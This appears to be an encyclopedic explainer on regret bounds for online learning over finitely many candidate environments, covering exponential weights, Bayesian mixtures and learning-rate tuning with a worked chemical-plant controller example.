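# Regret bounds for choosing among finitely many candidate environments: the number of hypotheses, the learning rate and safe learning

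## What does it mean to choose among finitely many candidate environments?

A regret bound is a mathematical guarantee on how much reward a learner can lose by starting out ignorant of its environment. The learner acts over a series of rounds and collects rewards. Its regret is the total a well-informed benchmark would have collected minus the total the learner did collect, and the bound sets an upper limit on that difference before the first round. Regret bounds come from online learning, the part of machine learning theory that studies sequences of decisions made on incomplete data. Statisticians, control engineers and economists also use them.

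Choosing among finitely many candidate environments is a learning problem simple enough to work out in detail. The learner starts with a list of fully specified environments, usually assumed to include the real one, and must act well before it can tell which one that is. In many settings, the bound on its regret (how much worse it does than if it had known the real environment from the start) grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a much longer list raises the bound only slightly. Researchers have since tried to use the same methods for learners that must also avoid danger while they learn.

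### A plant and a thousand simulators

Suppose engineers give a controller N = 1,000 simulators of a chemical plant. Exactly one is correct, but the controller does not know which. It has to run the real plant for T = 10,000 rounds, and in each round it reads the gauges, sets the valves and earns a reward between 0 and 1. A list of 1,000 candidates arises easily, for example from ten plausible values for each of three unknown physical constants. Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a controller in nearly the same position (their m is N here, and their N is T). They remark that a finite list of candidates gives engineers a natural way to include what they already know.

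Each simulator is a hypothesis, meaning one complete model of the environment. An environment is a rule that turns the history so far and the latest action into probabilities for the next observation. For hypothesis k the rule is

$$p_k(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action in round t, $y_t$ is what the learner then observes (the reward included), and $h_{t-1}$ is everything that came before. A policy is the matching rule for the learner's side, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$, the probability of each action given the history.

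Much of the theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP a state $s_t$ summarises everything in the past that matters for the future:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_1, a_1) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The plant's state might be the temperatures, pressures and valve positions at one instant. Muehlebach and colleagues analyse a version in which the next state is $f_k(s_t, a_t)$ plus random noise, and the candidate models differ only in the function $f_k$.

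The assumption that the true environment is on the list is called realizability. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, state it for any class of models, finite or not. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, require that some member of the family give the exact distribution of each observation, but they don't restrict how the inputs are chosen. This matters for a controller, which chooses its inputs based on everything it has seen. Realizability is plainly an idealisation for a real plant, because no simulator is exactly right, but it makes "the true hypothesis" well defined.

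### Scoring a forecast

The controller can sort its simulators only by how well they forecast, so it needs a score. The usual one is the logarithmic loss, or log loss:

$$\ell_t(k) = -\ln p_k(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t).$$

A simulator's loss is 0.22 if it gave probability 0.8 to what happened, 1.61 if it gave probability 0.2, and infinite if it gave probability 0.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another on the same scale:

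$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

This is the average extra log loss from forecasting with q when outcomes come from p. If the pressure in the plant rises in half of all rounds and a simulator's forecast is 0.8, the divergence is 0.22 per round. Swapping the two probabilities gives 0.19, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense.

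### Regret as a forecaster and regret as a decision-maker

The literature uses the word "regret" for two quantities that are easy to run together. Prediction regret compares the learner's forecasts with those of the best single hypothesis in hindsight. If $\hat p_t$ is the learner's own forecast in round t, then under log loss

$$R_{\mathrm{pred}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln \hat p_t(y_t) \; - \; \min_{k} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(k).$$

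Decision regret compares rewards. The benchmark is the best policy for the true environment, and

$$R_{\mathrm{dec}} = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{*}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{*}^{\mathrm{learner}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where the star marks expectations in the true environment and $r_t$ is the reward in round t.

Prediction regret can be zero while reward regret is large, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the controller keeps a feed valve at its low setting and earns 0.6 per round. All 1,000 simulators make the same predictions for the low setting but different ones for the high setting, where the true reward is 0.9. While the valve stays low, prediction regret is zero, but the controller forgoes 0.3 per round, or 3,000 over the whole run. In the opposite case, two simulators put the chance of a pressure rise at 0.5 and 0.8, the first is correct, and both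 have the same optimal policy. A controller that always forecasts with the second incurs 0.22 per round in extra log loss, or about 2,230 over the run, but loses no reward.

The two are connected, but only in one direction. Foster and Rakhlin show that under realizability, the expected prediction regret is at least as large as the expected sum, over all rounds, of the divergences between the true distribution and the learner's forecast. This holds however the learner picks its actions. So a learner with low prediction regret forecasts accurately, but only for the actions it takes, and those actions may not be informative.

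Even decision regret has several definitions. Foster and Rakhlin add up the shortfalls of T separate episodes, each starting from the same distribution. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, considers a single endless run and discounts later rewards by a constant factor per round. Muehlebach and colleagues compare against the policy the engineers have assigned to the true model, which need not be optimal for that model. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, compares against the best fixed action in hindsight and divides by the number of rounds. His benchmark suits problems in which an action affects only the current payoff. It would suit the plant poorly, because a different early action would have changed all the later readings, and one could not tell from the recorded sequence what that action would have earned.

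### How the weights move

Always trusting the simulator with the lowest total loss so far can fail badly on arbitrary data. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two forecasters, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, and outcomes that alternate so that the current leader is wrong every time. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that follows the leader makes 10,000 mistakes, while either forecaster alone makes 5,000.

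A correct simulator on the list does not necessarily rule out this problem. Hartline notes that following the leader is optimal when payoffs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but a plant under control does not produce independent draws, because each reading depends on what the controller did before. Foster and Rakhlin recommend methods built for arbitrary sequences in this situation, where the data are not chosen by an adversary but are too complex to model directly.

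Exponential weights, also known as Hedge or multiplicative weights, replaces the hard choice of a leader with a soft one. Hartline traces the method to papers by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and by Freund and Schapire in 1997. Every hypothesis k carries a weight $w_t(k)$, its share of the learner's belief after t rounds. With no reason to favour any of them, all start at 1/N, which is 0.001 in the plant. After each round the learner multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks with the loss, and rescales so that the weights again sum to one:

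$$w_t(k) = \frac{w_{t-1}(k)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_t(k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{t-1}(j)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_t(j)}}.$$

The number η > 0 is the learning rate, and it sets how strongly one round of evidence changes the weights. (Hartline works with payoffs and a rate ε, and multiplies a weight by 1 + ε for each unit of payoff, on a scale where the largest payoff is 1. That is the same rule with η = ln(1 + ε), so his example of doubling a weight after every success has η of about 0.69.)

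A shorter list of three simulators shows how the rule works. They differ only in the probability they assign to a pressure rise in the next round: 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. Each starts with a third of the weight. The gauge then shows two rises followed by a fall.

| Weights on A / B / C | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 |
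| After a rise | 0.354 / 0.338 / 0.308 | 0.533 / 0.333 / 0.133 | 0.912 / 0.087 / 0.001 |
| After a second rise | 0.375 / 0.341 / 0.284 | 0.688 / 0.269 / 0.043 | 0.991 / 0.009 / 0.000 |
| After a fall | 0.349 / 0.348 / 0.304 | 0.449 / 0.439 / 0.112 | 0.529 / 0.470 / 0.001 |

At η = 0.1, the weights barely change over three rounds, and even C, which forecast badly twice, keeps 30%. At η = 5, A has 99% of the weight after two readings, then loses almost half of it after a single fall. If B is the correct simulator, two rises in a row occur one time in four, so a learner with η = 5 would often put nearly all its weight on the wrong model. Hartline describes the same tradeoff for data that an adversary may choose, where a small rate is stable but slow to find what works, and a large one adjusts quickly but is easily thrown off by noise.

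The middle column is Bayes' rule. With log loss and η = 1 the factor $e^{-\eta \ell_t(k)}$ is just $p_k(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$, the probability that hypothesis k gave to the observation, and the update becomes

$$w_t(k) = \frac{w_{t-1}(k)\, p_k(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)}{\sum_j w_{t-1}(j)\, p_j(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)},$$

prior times likelihood, divided by the total. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) makes the same identification for a general family of forecasters: the normalised weights are the posterior distribution. The learner's own choice of action does not disturb the calculation. Given the history, the controller picks $a_t$ with the same probability whichever simulator is correct, so that probability cancels. For any other η the likelihood enters raised to the power η, and η = 5 therefore treats each reading as if the gauge had shown it five times.

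Whether η = 1 corresponds to Bayesian updating depends on the units of the loss. Muehlebach and colleagues score their models by squared prediction error, which they treat as a negative log-likelihood because the noise is Gaussian. They say that η near 1 samples from the posterior and a large η greedily picks the leading model. But for Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, the negative log-likelihood is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The exact Bayesian rate for raw squared errors is therefore 1/(2σ²), so a controller that uses η = 1 on a very noisy plant gives its data too much weight.

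The learner still needs a rule for turning the weights into a prediction or an action. A forecaster can predict with the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, which for log loss with η = 1 is the Bayesian forecast. It can also draw one hypothesis at random according to the weights and predict with that. Averaging makes less sense for actions. If the best setting for a valve is fully open under half the simulators and fully shut under the other half, halfway may be the worst setting. The controller of Muehlebach and colleagues draws a model, follows that model's policy for a fixed number of rounds, and then draws again.

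### What a round reveals

Learners differ in what they see after acting. Under full information, the learner can score every hypothesis after each round, whatever action it took. Weather forecasting is an example, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. In Hartline's basic model, the learner also sees the payoff of every action, including those it didn't take.

A decision-maker usually sees only the result of its own action, and this alone can make a sensible-looking rule fail. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, one option always pays 1/2, and a second pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the second option pays 0 on its one trial and the learner never returns to it. The learner then loses 1/4 per round on average, or about 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. If each round revealed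 both payoffs, the second option's average would soon rise above 1/2 and the learner would switch to it.

The plant falls between these cases. Every simulator gives a probability for what follows the action taken, so the controller can score all 1,000 of them in every round. It therefore has full information for forecasting, but it never sees the rewards that other valve settings would have brought. The scores also help only when they differ between simulators. If the feed valve stays low and all the simulators make the same predictions for that setting, every weight shrinks by the same factor and rescaling restores it, so after 10,000 rounds every simulator still has weight 0.001. Muehlebach and colleagues add random disturbances to the control signal so that the candidate models keep making different predictions.

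Trying the high setting may itself cause a large loss. If the setting is merely inefficient, the controller turns the valve back and has lost a fraction of one round's reward. If it cracks the pressure vessel in round 100, and the best policy would have gone on earning 0.9 per round, the loss is 8,910 and nothing the controller learns afterwards reduces it. Kosoy calls an unrecoverable state like this a trap. In Foster and Rakhlin's episodic setting, the damage does not carry over, because the next episode starts with a new vessel.

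## Why does regret grow only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses?

Suppose the controller only makes forecasts, a human operator sets the valves, and each of the 1,000 simulators gets a score after every round. A wrong forecast then does not crack a pressure vessel. Starting out ignorant adds very little to the controller's regret, and a list of a million simulators would add only about twice as much as a list of 1,000. The reason is easiest to see when one simulator never makes a mistake.

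### Elimination by majority vote

Let each simulator give a plain forecast for the next round, either "the pressure will rise" or "it won't". One of the N simulators is always right, but the controller does not know which. It keeps a list of the simulators that have made no mistake so far and forecasts whatever the majority of them forecast. Whenever the controller is wrong, at least half of the surviving simulators were wrong too, and it strikes them off. After m mistakes at most $N/2^m$ simulators remain. The perfect one is always among them, so $N/2^m \ge 1$, which means

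$$m \le \log_2 N.$$

For N = 1,000 simulators, the base-2 logarithm is 9.97, so the controller makes at most 9 mistakes, whether the run lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. For a million simulators, it makes at most 19. Doubling the list adds one mistake to the bound, because one mistake is enough to cut the longer list back to its old size. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) call this rule the Halving Algorithm and trace it to Barzdin and Freivalds, who worked on a version for infinite lists in the early 1970s.

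No rule can do much better than logarithmic growth. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* states that for any algorithm there is a problem with a perfect forecaster in which the mistakes grow in proportion to log N, provided the run is long enough. For example, eight simulators can cover all eight possible patterns of rises and falls over three rounds. Whatever the controller forecasts, it can then be wrong in all three rounds while one simulator is right every time.

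Elimination gives a simulator full weight until its first mistake and none afterwards. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, this breaks down once every simulator has erred, which usually happens quickly. Littlestone and Warmuth instead keep the simulators that err and multiply their weights by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1. The controller then follows whichever forecast has more total weight behind it. This is exponential weights with a loss of 1 per mistake and $\beta = e^{-\eta}$, and setting β = 0 gives the Halving Algorithm.

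The proof barely changes. When the controller errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most (1+β)/2 of what it was. The total starts at N, and it can never be smaller than $\beta^{m_k}$, the weight left to a hypothesis k that has made $m_k$ mistakes. Solving for the controller's own number of mistakes gives

$$m \le \frac{\ln N + m_k \ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\big(2/(1+\beta)\big)}.$$

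With β = 1/2, N = 1,000 and a best simulator that errs 10 times, the bound is 48 mistakes. About 24 of those come from the number of simulators, and 24 come from the best simulator's errors, each of which adds 2.4. This multiplier makes the bound weak when the best simulator errs often. If it is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 rounds, the bound allows the controller more than 2,400 mistakes. Changing β can push the multiplier towards 2 but not below it. Littlestone and Warmuth bring it arbitrarily close to 1 by randomising, so that if 70% of the weight is behind a forecast, the controller makes that forecast with probability 0.7.

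### Bayesian forecasts under log loss

A simulator that gives probabilities is never simply right or wrong, so there is nothing to strike off. The controller can instead forecast with the weighted average of all the simulators' probabilities and update the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$\hat p_t(y_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_{t-1}(k)\, p_k(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t).$$

Multiply these forecasts together over the whole run. The denominator of each Bayesian update cancels against the next factor, and what remains is

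$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \hat p_t(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_j(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_k(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The equality means that the mixture gave the observed sequence the average of the probabilities that the N simulators gave it. The inequality holds because an average of N non-negative numbers is at least 1/N of any one of them. Taking negative logarithms turns the products into sums of log losses and the factor 1/N into ln N:

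$$R_{\mathrm{pred}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln \hat p_t(y_t) - \min_k \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(k) \;\le\; \ln N.$$

Foster and Rakhlin, who give this proof, consider the result arguably the simplest in online learning. DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman used such Bayesian merging in 1988, according to Vovk, whose own algorithm generalises the method.

We can check this bound on the earlier example of simulators A, B and C, with two rises and then a fall. The mixture gave the three readings probabilities of 0.5, 0.62 and 0.306, which multiply to 0.095. That is the average of 0.128, 0.125 and 0.032, the probabilities that the three simulators gave to the whole sequence. The mixture's total log loss is 2.35, and that of A, the best simulator in hindsight, is 2.06. The difference of 0.30 is well under the limit of ln 3 = 1.10.

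If the true environment is on the list, the summed expected divergence between the truth and the forecasts cannot exceed the expected prediction regret, so the same limit covers it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_*(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)\,\|\,\hat p_t\big)\Big] \le \ln N.$$

The limit is 6.9 for 1,000 simulators and 13.8 for a million, and it does not depend on the number of rounds, T. Over 10,000 rounds, a total of 6.9 averages less than 0.0007 per round. Each forecast of 0.8 when the true probability is 0.5 adds 0.22 to the total, so with 1,000 simulators the mixture can be that far off in only about 31 rounds on average, however long the run lasts. The limit also holds when the controller sets the valves itself, but only for the settings it uses.

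The controller has to average the simulators' forecasts to get this bound. If it instead drew one simulator at random and used only that forecast, its loss would be infinite whenever the forecast gave probability 0 to what then occurred, however little weight that simulator had. The mixture's loss stays finite as long as some simulator with positive weight gave the event positive probability.

Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, consider a wider family of losses for which averaging helps. A loss is η-exp-concave if $e^{-\eta \ell}$ is a concave function of the forecast, and the regret is then at most (ln N)/η, which again does not depend on T. Log loss meets this condition with η = 1. Squared error meets it with η = 1/8 when forecasts and outcomes lie between −1 and 1, which gives a limit of 8 ln N, or 55 for 1,000 simulators. Foster and Rakhlin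 describe a more elaborate way of combining forecasts, which they credit to Vovk, that allows η = 1/2 on the same interval and lowers the limit to 2 ln N, or 13.8.

### Any loss between 0 and 1

Many losses do not have such a convenient shape. A missed alarm might incur a loss of 1 and a correct one a loss of 0, with no intermediate forecast to average towards. Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) had already given one construction that covers both Bayes' rule and the method of Littlestone and Warmuth. Freund and Schapire then adapted the weight update to any losses between 0 and 1 in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1995), and named the result Hedge. Their opening example is a gambler who splits a fixed stake among his friends before each horse race and wants to do nearly as well as if he had given it all to the luckiest friend.

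The learner's loss in round t is the weighted average of the hypotheses' losses,

$$\bar\ell_t = \sum_k w_{t-1}(k)\,\ell_t(k),$$

which is also its expected loss if it draws one hypothesis according to the weights and follows that one. Write $L_t(k)$ for the total loss of hypothesis k after t rounds, and let $W_t$ be the sum of the weights before rescaling:

$$W_t = \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{-\eta L_t(k)}, \qquad W_0 = N.$$

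In round t each term of the sum shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta \ell_t(k)}$. Since $w_{t-1}(k)$ is that term's share of the sum,

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_{k} w_{t-1}(k)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(k)}.$$

The proof now needs Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about bounded random quantities. For any random X between 0 and 1,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta X}\big] \le -\eta\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

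Let X be the loss of a hypothesis drawn according to the weights. Its mean is $\bar\ell_t$, so

$$\ln \frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \le -\eta\,\bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Adding this up over T rounds cancels every W except the last and the first:

$$\ln W_T - \ln N \le -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so $\ln W_T \ge -\eta L_T(k)$ for every k. Substituting this on the left, rearranging and dividing by η gives

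$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\ell_t - L_T(k) \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The inequality holds for every k, so it holds for whichever hypothesis turns out best. Foster and Rakhlin note that Hoeffding's lemma is the only step that isn't routine. If the losses range over an interval of width L instead of 1, the last term becomes $\eta L^2 T/8$. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler proof of a looser bound, with $\eta T/2$ in place of $\eta T/8$.

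The (ln N)/η term is the cost of a long list. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) contains a version of the proof that makes this easy to see, because it follows the weight of a single hypothesis. In each round,

$$\bar\ell_t - \ell_t(k) \le \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{w_t(k)}{w_{t-1}(k)} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

Apart from a small term of η/8 per round, the learner can do worse than hypothesis k only in rounds when k's share of the weight grows. That share starts at 1/N and cannot exceed 1, so it can grow by at most a factor of N over the whole run. Because the update multiplies weights, the learner's total excess loss relative to k is limited by the logarithm of this growth, and a million-fold rise takes only twice as much accumulated evidence as a thousand-fold rise.

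The ηT/8 term accounts for the extra loss from reacting to noise. Suppose one hypothesis loses 1 in odd rounds and the other loses 1 in even rounds. With η = 0.1, the learner starts each pair of rounds with equal weights and loses 0.5. It then raises the weight of the hypothesis that has just done well to 52.5%, and that hypothesis loses in the next round. The learner therefore loses 1.025 every two rounds, while each hypothesis loses 1. Over 10,000 rounds its regret is 125, which equals ηT/8. A round in which all the hypotheses have the same loss adds nothing to the regret.

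For the plant with η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the limit on regret is 69 + 125 = 194 with 1,000 simulators and 138 + 125 = 263 with a million. A smaller η would reduce the second term, which comes from noise, but increase the first, which comes from the number of simulators, N. The best η therefore depends on both N and T.

The cost of noise can also be much lower than ηT/8. Freund and Schapire's own bound, written with η, is

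$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\ell_t \le \frac{\ln N + \eta\, L_T(k)}{1 - e^{-\eta}}.$$

If some simulator has zero loss and η = 1, the learner's total loss is at most 10.9 for N = 1,000, however long the run. The two-term bound would allow a loss of 1,257 over 10,000 rounds. So when the list contains a perfect hypothesis, Hedge's loss is at most a constant times ln N, which is the same kind of guarantee that elimination gives.

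### Unequal starting weights

In all of these bounds, N comes in only through the starting weight 1/N. If hypothesis k starts with weight π(k) instead, and the starting weights sum to 1, then $W_0 = 1$ and $W_T \ge \pi(k)\, e^{-\eta L_T(k)}$. The rest of the proof stays the same, and the result is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\ell_t - L_T(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{1}{\pi(k)} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

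Under log loss with η = 1, the regret bound for hypothesis k is ln(1/π(k)), where π(k) is its starting weight. Freund and Schapire call the starting weights a prior and advise giving the most weight to the options one expects to do best. But the proof doesn't require π(k) to be the actual probability that k is true. The weights have a fixed total, so giving one hypothesis more weight lowers its regret bound and raises it for others.

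Giving more weight to a few hypotheses can lower the limit on regret substantially if one of them is correct, and raise it only slightly if none is. Suppose the plant's engineers find ten of the 1,000 simulators especially plausible, so they divide half of the weight among those ten and the other half among the remaining 990. If one of the ten is correct, the limit under log loss falls from 6.9 to ln 20 = 3.0. If none of them is, it rises only to ln 1,980 = 7.6. Reserving half of the weight for the other simulators ensures that the limit never rises by more than ln 2 = 0.7, however poorly the engineers choose their favourites.

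Near-duplicate hypotheses also raise the regret bound less than the count N suggests. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if k of the N forecasters each make at most m mistakes, then ln(N/k) replaces ln N in their bound. Freund and Schapire prove the same for Hedge, using the combined starting weight of any group of hypotheses and the largest loss in the group. If the engineers tried a hundred values instead of ten for each of the three physical constants, they would have a million simulators. But if about 1,000 of those forecast almost as well as the best one, ln(N/k) is still 6.9. A finer grid therefore raises the bound much less than adding a million different theories of the plant would.

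A list can even be infinite, as long as one can number its members. Equal weights are then impossible, but the weights

$$\pi(i) = \frac{1}{i(i+1)}, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

sum to 1. Littlestone and Warmuth use them for this purpose, as do the proofs in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025). Hypothesis number i then costs ln(i(i+1)), or 13.8 for the thousandth. That is twice what it would cost on a list known to stop at 1,000, and in exchange the list never has to stop. Halving the weight at each step, with $\pi(i) = 2^{-i}$, also gives a total of 1, but the thousandth hypothesis would then cost 693. So the order of the list matters, and hypotheses that one considers likely should come early.

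No computer can update infinitely many weights, so Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm runs only the first forecasters on the list and adds more after each mistake. The steeper prior requires fewer forecasters. With β = 1/2, after 20 mistakes the algorithm would be running about 97,000 forecasters under the weights 1/(i(i+1)), but only 17 under $2^{-i}$.

Mourtada and Maillard use unequal weights to let new forecasters join during a run. If $m_\tau$ forecasters arrive in round τ, each gets a starting weight of $1/(\tau m_\tau)$, and the regret against any one of them, counted from its arrival, is at most

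$$\frac{1}{\eta}\big(\ln m_\tau + \ln \tau + \ln(1 + \ln T)\big).$$

Under log loss, the regret for a single simulator that engineers add to the plant in round 5,000 is at most 10.8 by round 10,000. Forecasters that arrive later do not raise this bound.

### What the proof needs

The derivation of the two-term bound doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true or that the losses follow a probability distribution. It uses Hoeffding's lemma, which applies to random quantities, but the only randomness here is the learner's own draw from its list of hypotheses. Littlestone and Warmuth make no probabilistic assumptions about the data, and Freund and Schapire allow an adversary to choose the losses after seeing the learner's current weights. If the learner follows a single hypothesis drawn at random, the adversary in Foster and Rakhlin's version may know the weights but not the result of the draw.

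Because this guarantee is so general, it only limits the controller's expected mistakes relative to those of the best simulator. If the best of the 1,000 simulators is wrong in 4,000 of 10,000 rounds, the bound with η = 0.1 allows the controller 4,194 expected mistakes, which is close to the best simulator's total but still poor forecasting. Only the limit on divergence from the truth requires the true environment to be on the list.

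The logarithm applies to losses, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of simulators because the controller has to run every one in every round. That takes 10 million forecasts for the plant and would take 10 billion with a million simulators. Littlestone and Warmuth warn that many function classes are too large for this to be practical, even when the bound on mistakes is small.

The proof needs a score for every hypothesis in every round, because $W_t$ includes all of their losses. The electricity paper relaxes this slightly for specialised forecasters that sometimes give no forecast. Their weights stay fixed while they are inactive, and the bound covers the rounds in which they are active. This works because the learner also leaves inactive forecasters out of its average. A missing score for an untried valve setting is different, because the setting was available all along.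 For a learner that sees only the results of its own decisions, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) gives a regret bound that still has a term of order ln N, but that term has a multiplier, and the bound adds a separate exploration term that can grow with T.

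## How should the learning rate be set?

If the number of rounds, T, is known in advance, the controller can set η at the start to the value that minimizes the bound on Hedge's regret, (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

### Balancing the two terms

The two terms multiply to (T ln N)/8 whatever η is, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

$$\eta^* = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln N}{T}}, \qquad \text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

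For the plant, with T = 10,000 rounds and N = 1,000 simulators, the best learning rate is about 0.074 and the limit on regret is 186. With a million simulators, the best rate is about 0.105 and the limit is 263, so squaring the number of simulators multiplies the limit by only √2. The limit also grows with the square root of T, so a run 100 times as long has a limit ten times as high, which is a tenth as much regret per round.

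The controller doesn't need to get η exactly right. If it uses c times the best rate, the first term is divided by c and the second is multiplied by c. Both were equal to half of the best limit, so the new limit is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(c + \frac{1}{c}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

A rate that is twice or half the best one raises the limit by 25%, and a tenfold error in either direction raises it about fivefold. The earlier limit of 1,257 for η = 1 is so large because that rate is 13.5 times the best one for the plant. (Log loss is an exception, because its bound has no ηT/8 term for noise.)

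This tolerance also limits the harm from setting the rate with a loose bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* minimises a simpler bound, with ηT/2 as the noise term, and gets η = √(2 ln N/T), exactly half of η*. At this rate, the simpler bound limits regret to 372, while the tighter bound limits it to 232.

Hartline analyses a closely related method that makes the two terms easier to picture. The learner gives every option a random head start before the first round, then always follows the option with the highest total payoff, including its head start. Exponential weights is equivalent to this method with a particular distribution of head starts. A typical head start is about 1/η, and the largest of N is about (ln N)/η, so following a poor option because of its head start can add about (ln N)/η to the regret. Larger head starts also make the leader change less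 often, since one round's payoffs change it with a probability of at most about η. Over T rounds, these changes add regret proportional to ηT.

The formula for η* assumes losses between 0 and 1. If the losses of different hypotheses can differ by up to L in a round, the best rate is η*/L and the regret bound is L times as large. Setting the rate for a controller that scores its simulators in dollars therefore requires knowing in advance how large the differences can get.

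### The worst case

No method can guarantee regret much below √(T ln N/2) on every sequence of losses. Suppose a separate fair coin decides whether each simulator's loss in each round is 0 or 1. Past losses then don't help predict the next round, so every learner's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is 5,000. Each simulator's total loss also averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, but the best of 1,000 simulators will finish about 162 below that on average. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 162, not far below the 186 that the formula gives.

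Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1997 that √(T ln N/2) is the best possible regret bound when N and T both grow without bound. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) study the case where N, which they write as k, is fixed. They show that, for any learning rate that is constant or only falls over time, Hedge can have a regret of √(T ln N/2) as T grows if N is even, and slightly less if N is odd.

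Their adversary exploits the two terms of the bound one after the other. It first divides the hypotheses into two equal groups that lose in alternate rounds, like the two hypotheses in the earlier example of the noise term. It then picks one hypothesis and lets it win every remaining round, about $T^{3/4}$ of them, while the learner slowly shifts its weight to it. In the plant, with η at 0.074, the first 9,000 rounds would add about 84 to the regret and the last 1,000 about 93. The total of 177 is close to the limit of 186, so a single run can incur nearly all the regret that the two terms allow.

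Varying the learning rate arbitrarily, or drawing it at random in each round, cannot reduce the worst-case regret by much. Gravin and colleagues prove that it is still at least two-thirds of √(T ln N/2) for even N, and they suspect that the best limit is lower when there are few hypotheses than when there are many.

Structure in the list of hypotheses doesn't help Hedge in the worst case either. For example, each hypothesis might be a set of m faulty sensors out of d, with a loss equal to the sum of those sensors' losses. With 5 faulty sensors among 50, there are about 2.1 million hypotheses but only 50 sensor losses to learn. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) shows that, for any constant η, some sequence of losses gives Hedge a regret of order √(T m ln(d/m)). This is about as bad as the worst case for an unstructured list of the same size, because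 m ln(d/m) is of the same order as the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

### When the length of the run is unknown

The controller cannot compute η* without knowing how long the plant will run. One solution is to guess a short run, then restart with equal weights and twice the horizon whenever the guess proves too low. This "doubling trick" creates blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, each with its own tuned rate. The regret limit grows by a factor of √2 from one block to the next, so the limits add up to at most about 3.4 times the limit for a known T. For the plant, the sum over 10,000 rounds is about 504, compared with 186 when T is known.

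Lowering the rate a little every round works better. The learner keeps the total loss $L_{t-1}(k)$ of every hypothesis and recomputes all the weights with the current rate:

$$w_{t-1}(k) \propto e^{-\eta_t L_{t-1}(k)}, \qquad \eta_t = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{t}}.$$

It therefore forgets nothing, but it gives old and new losses equal importance under the new rate. In the plant the rate is 0.53 in round 100 and 0.053 in round 10,000. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, quote a bound by Chernov and Zhdanov for any falling sequence of rates:

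$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta_T} + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t.$$

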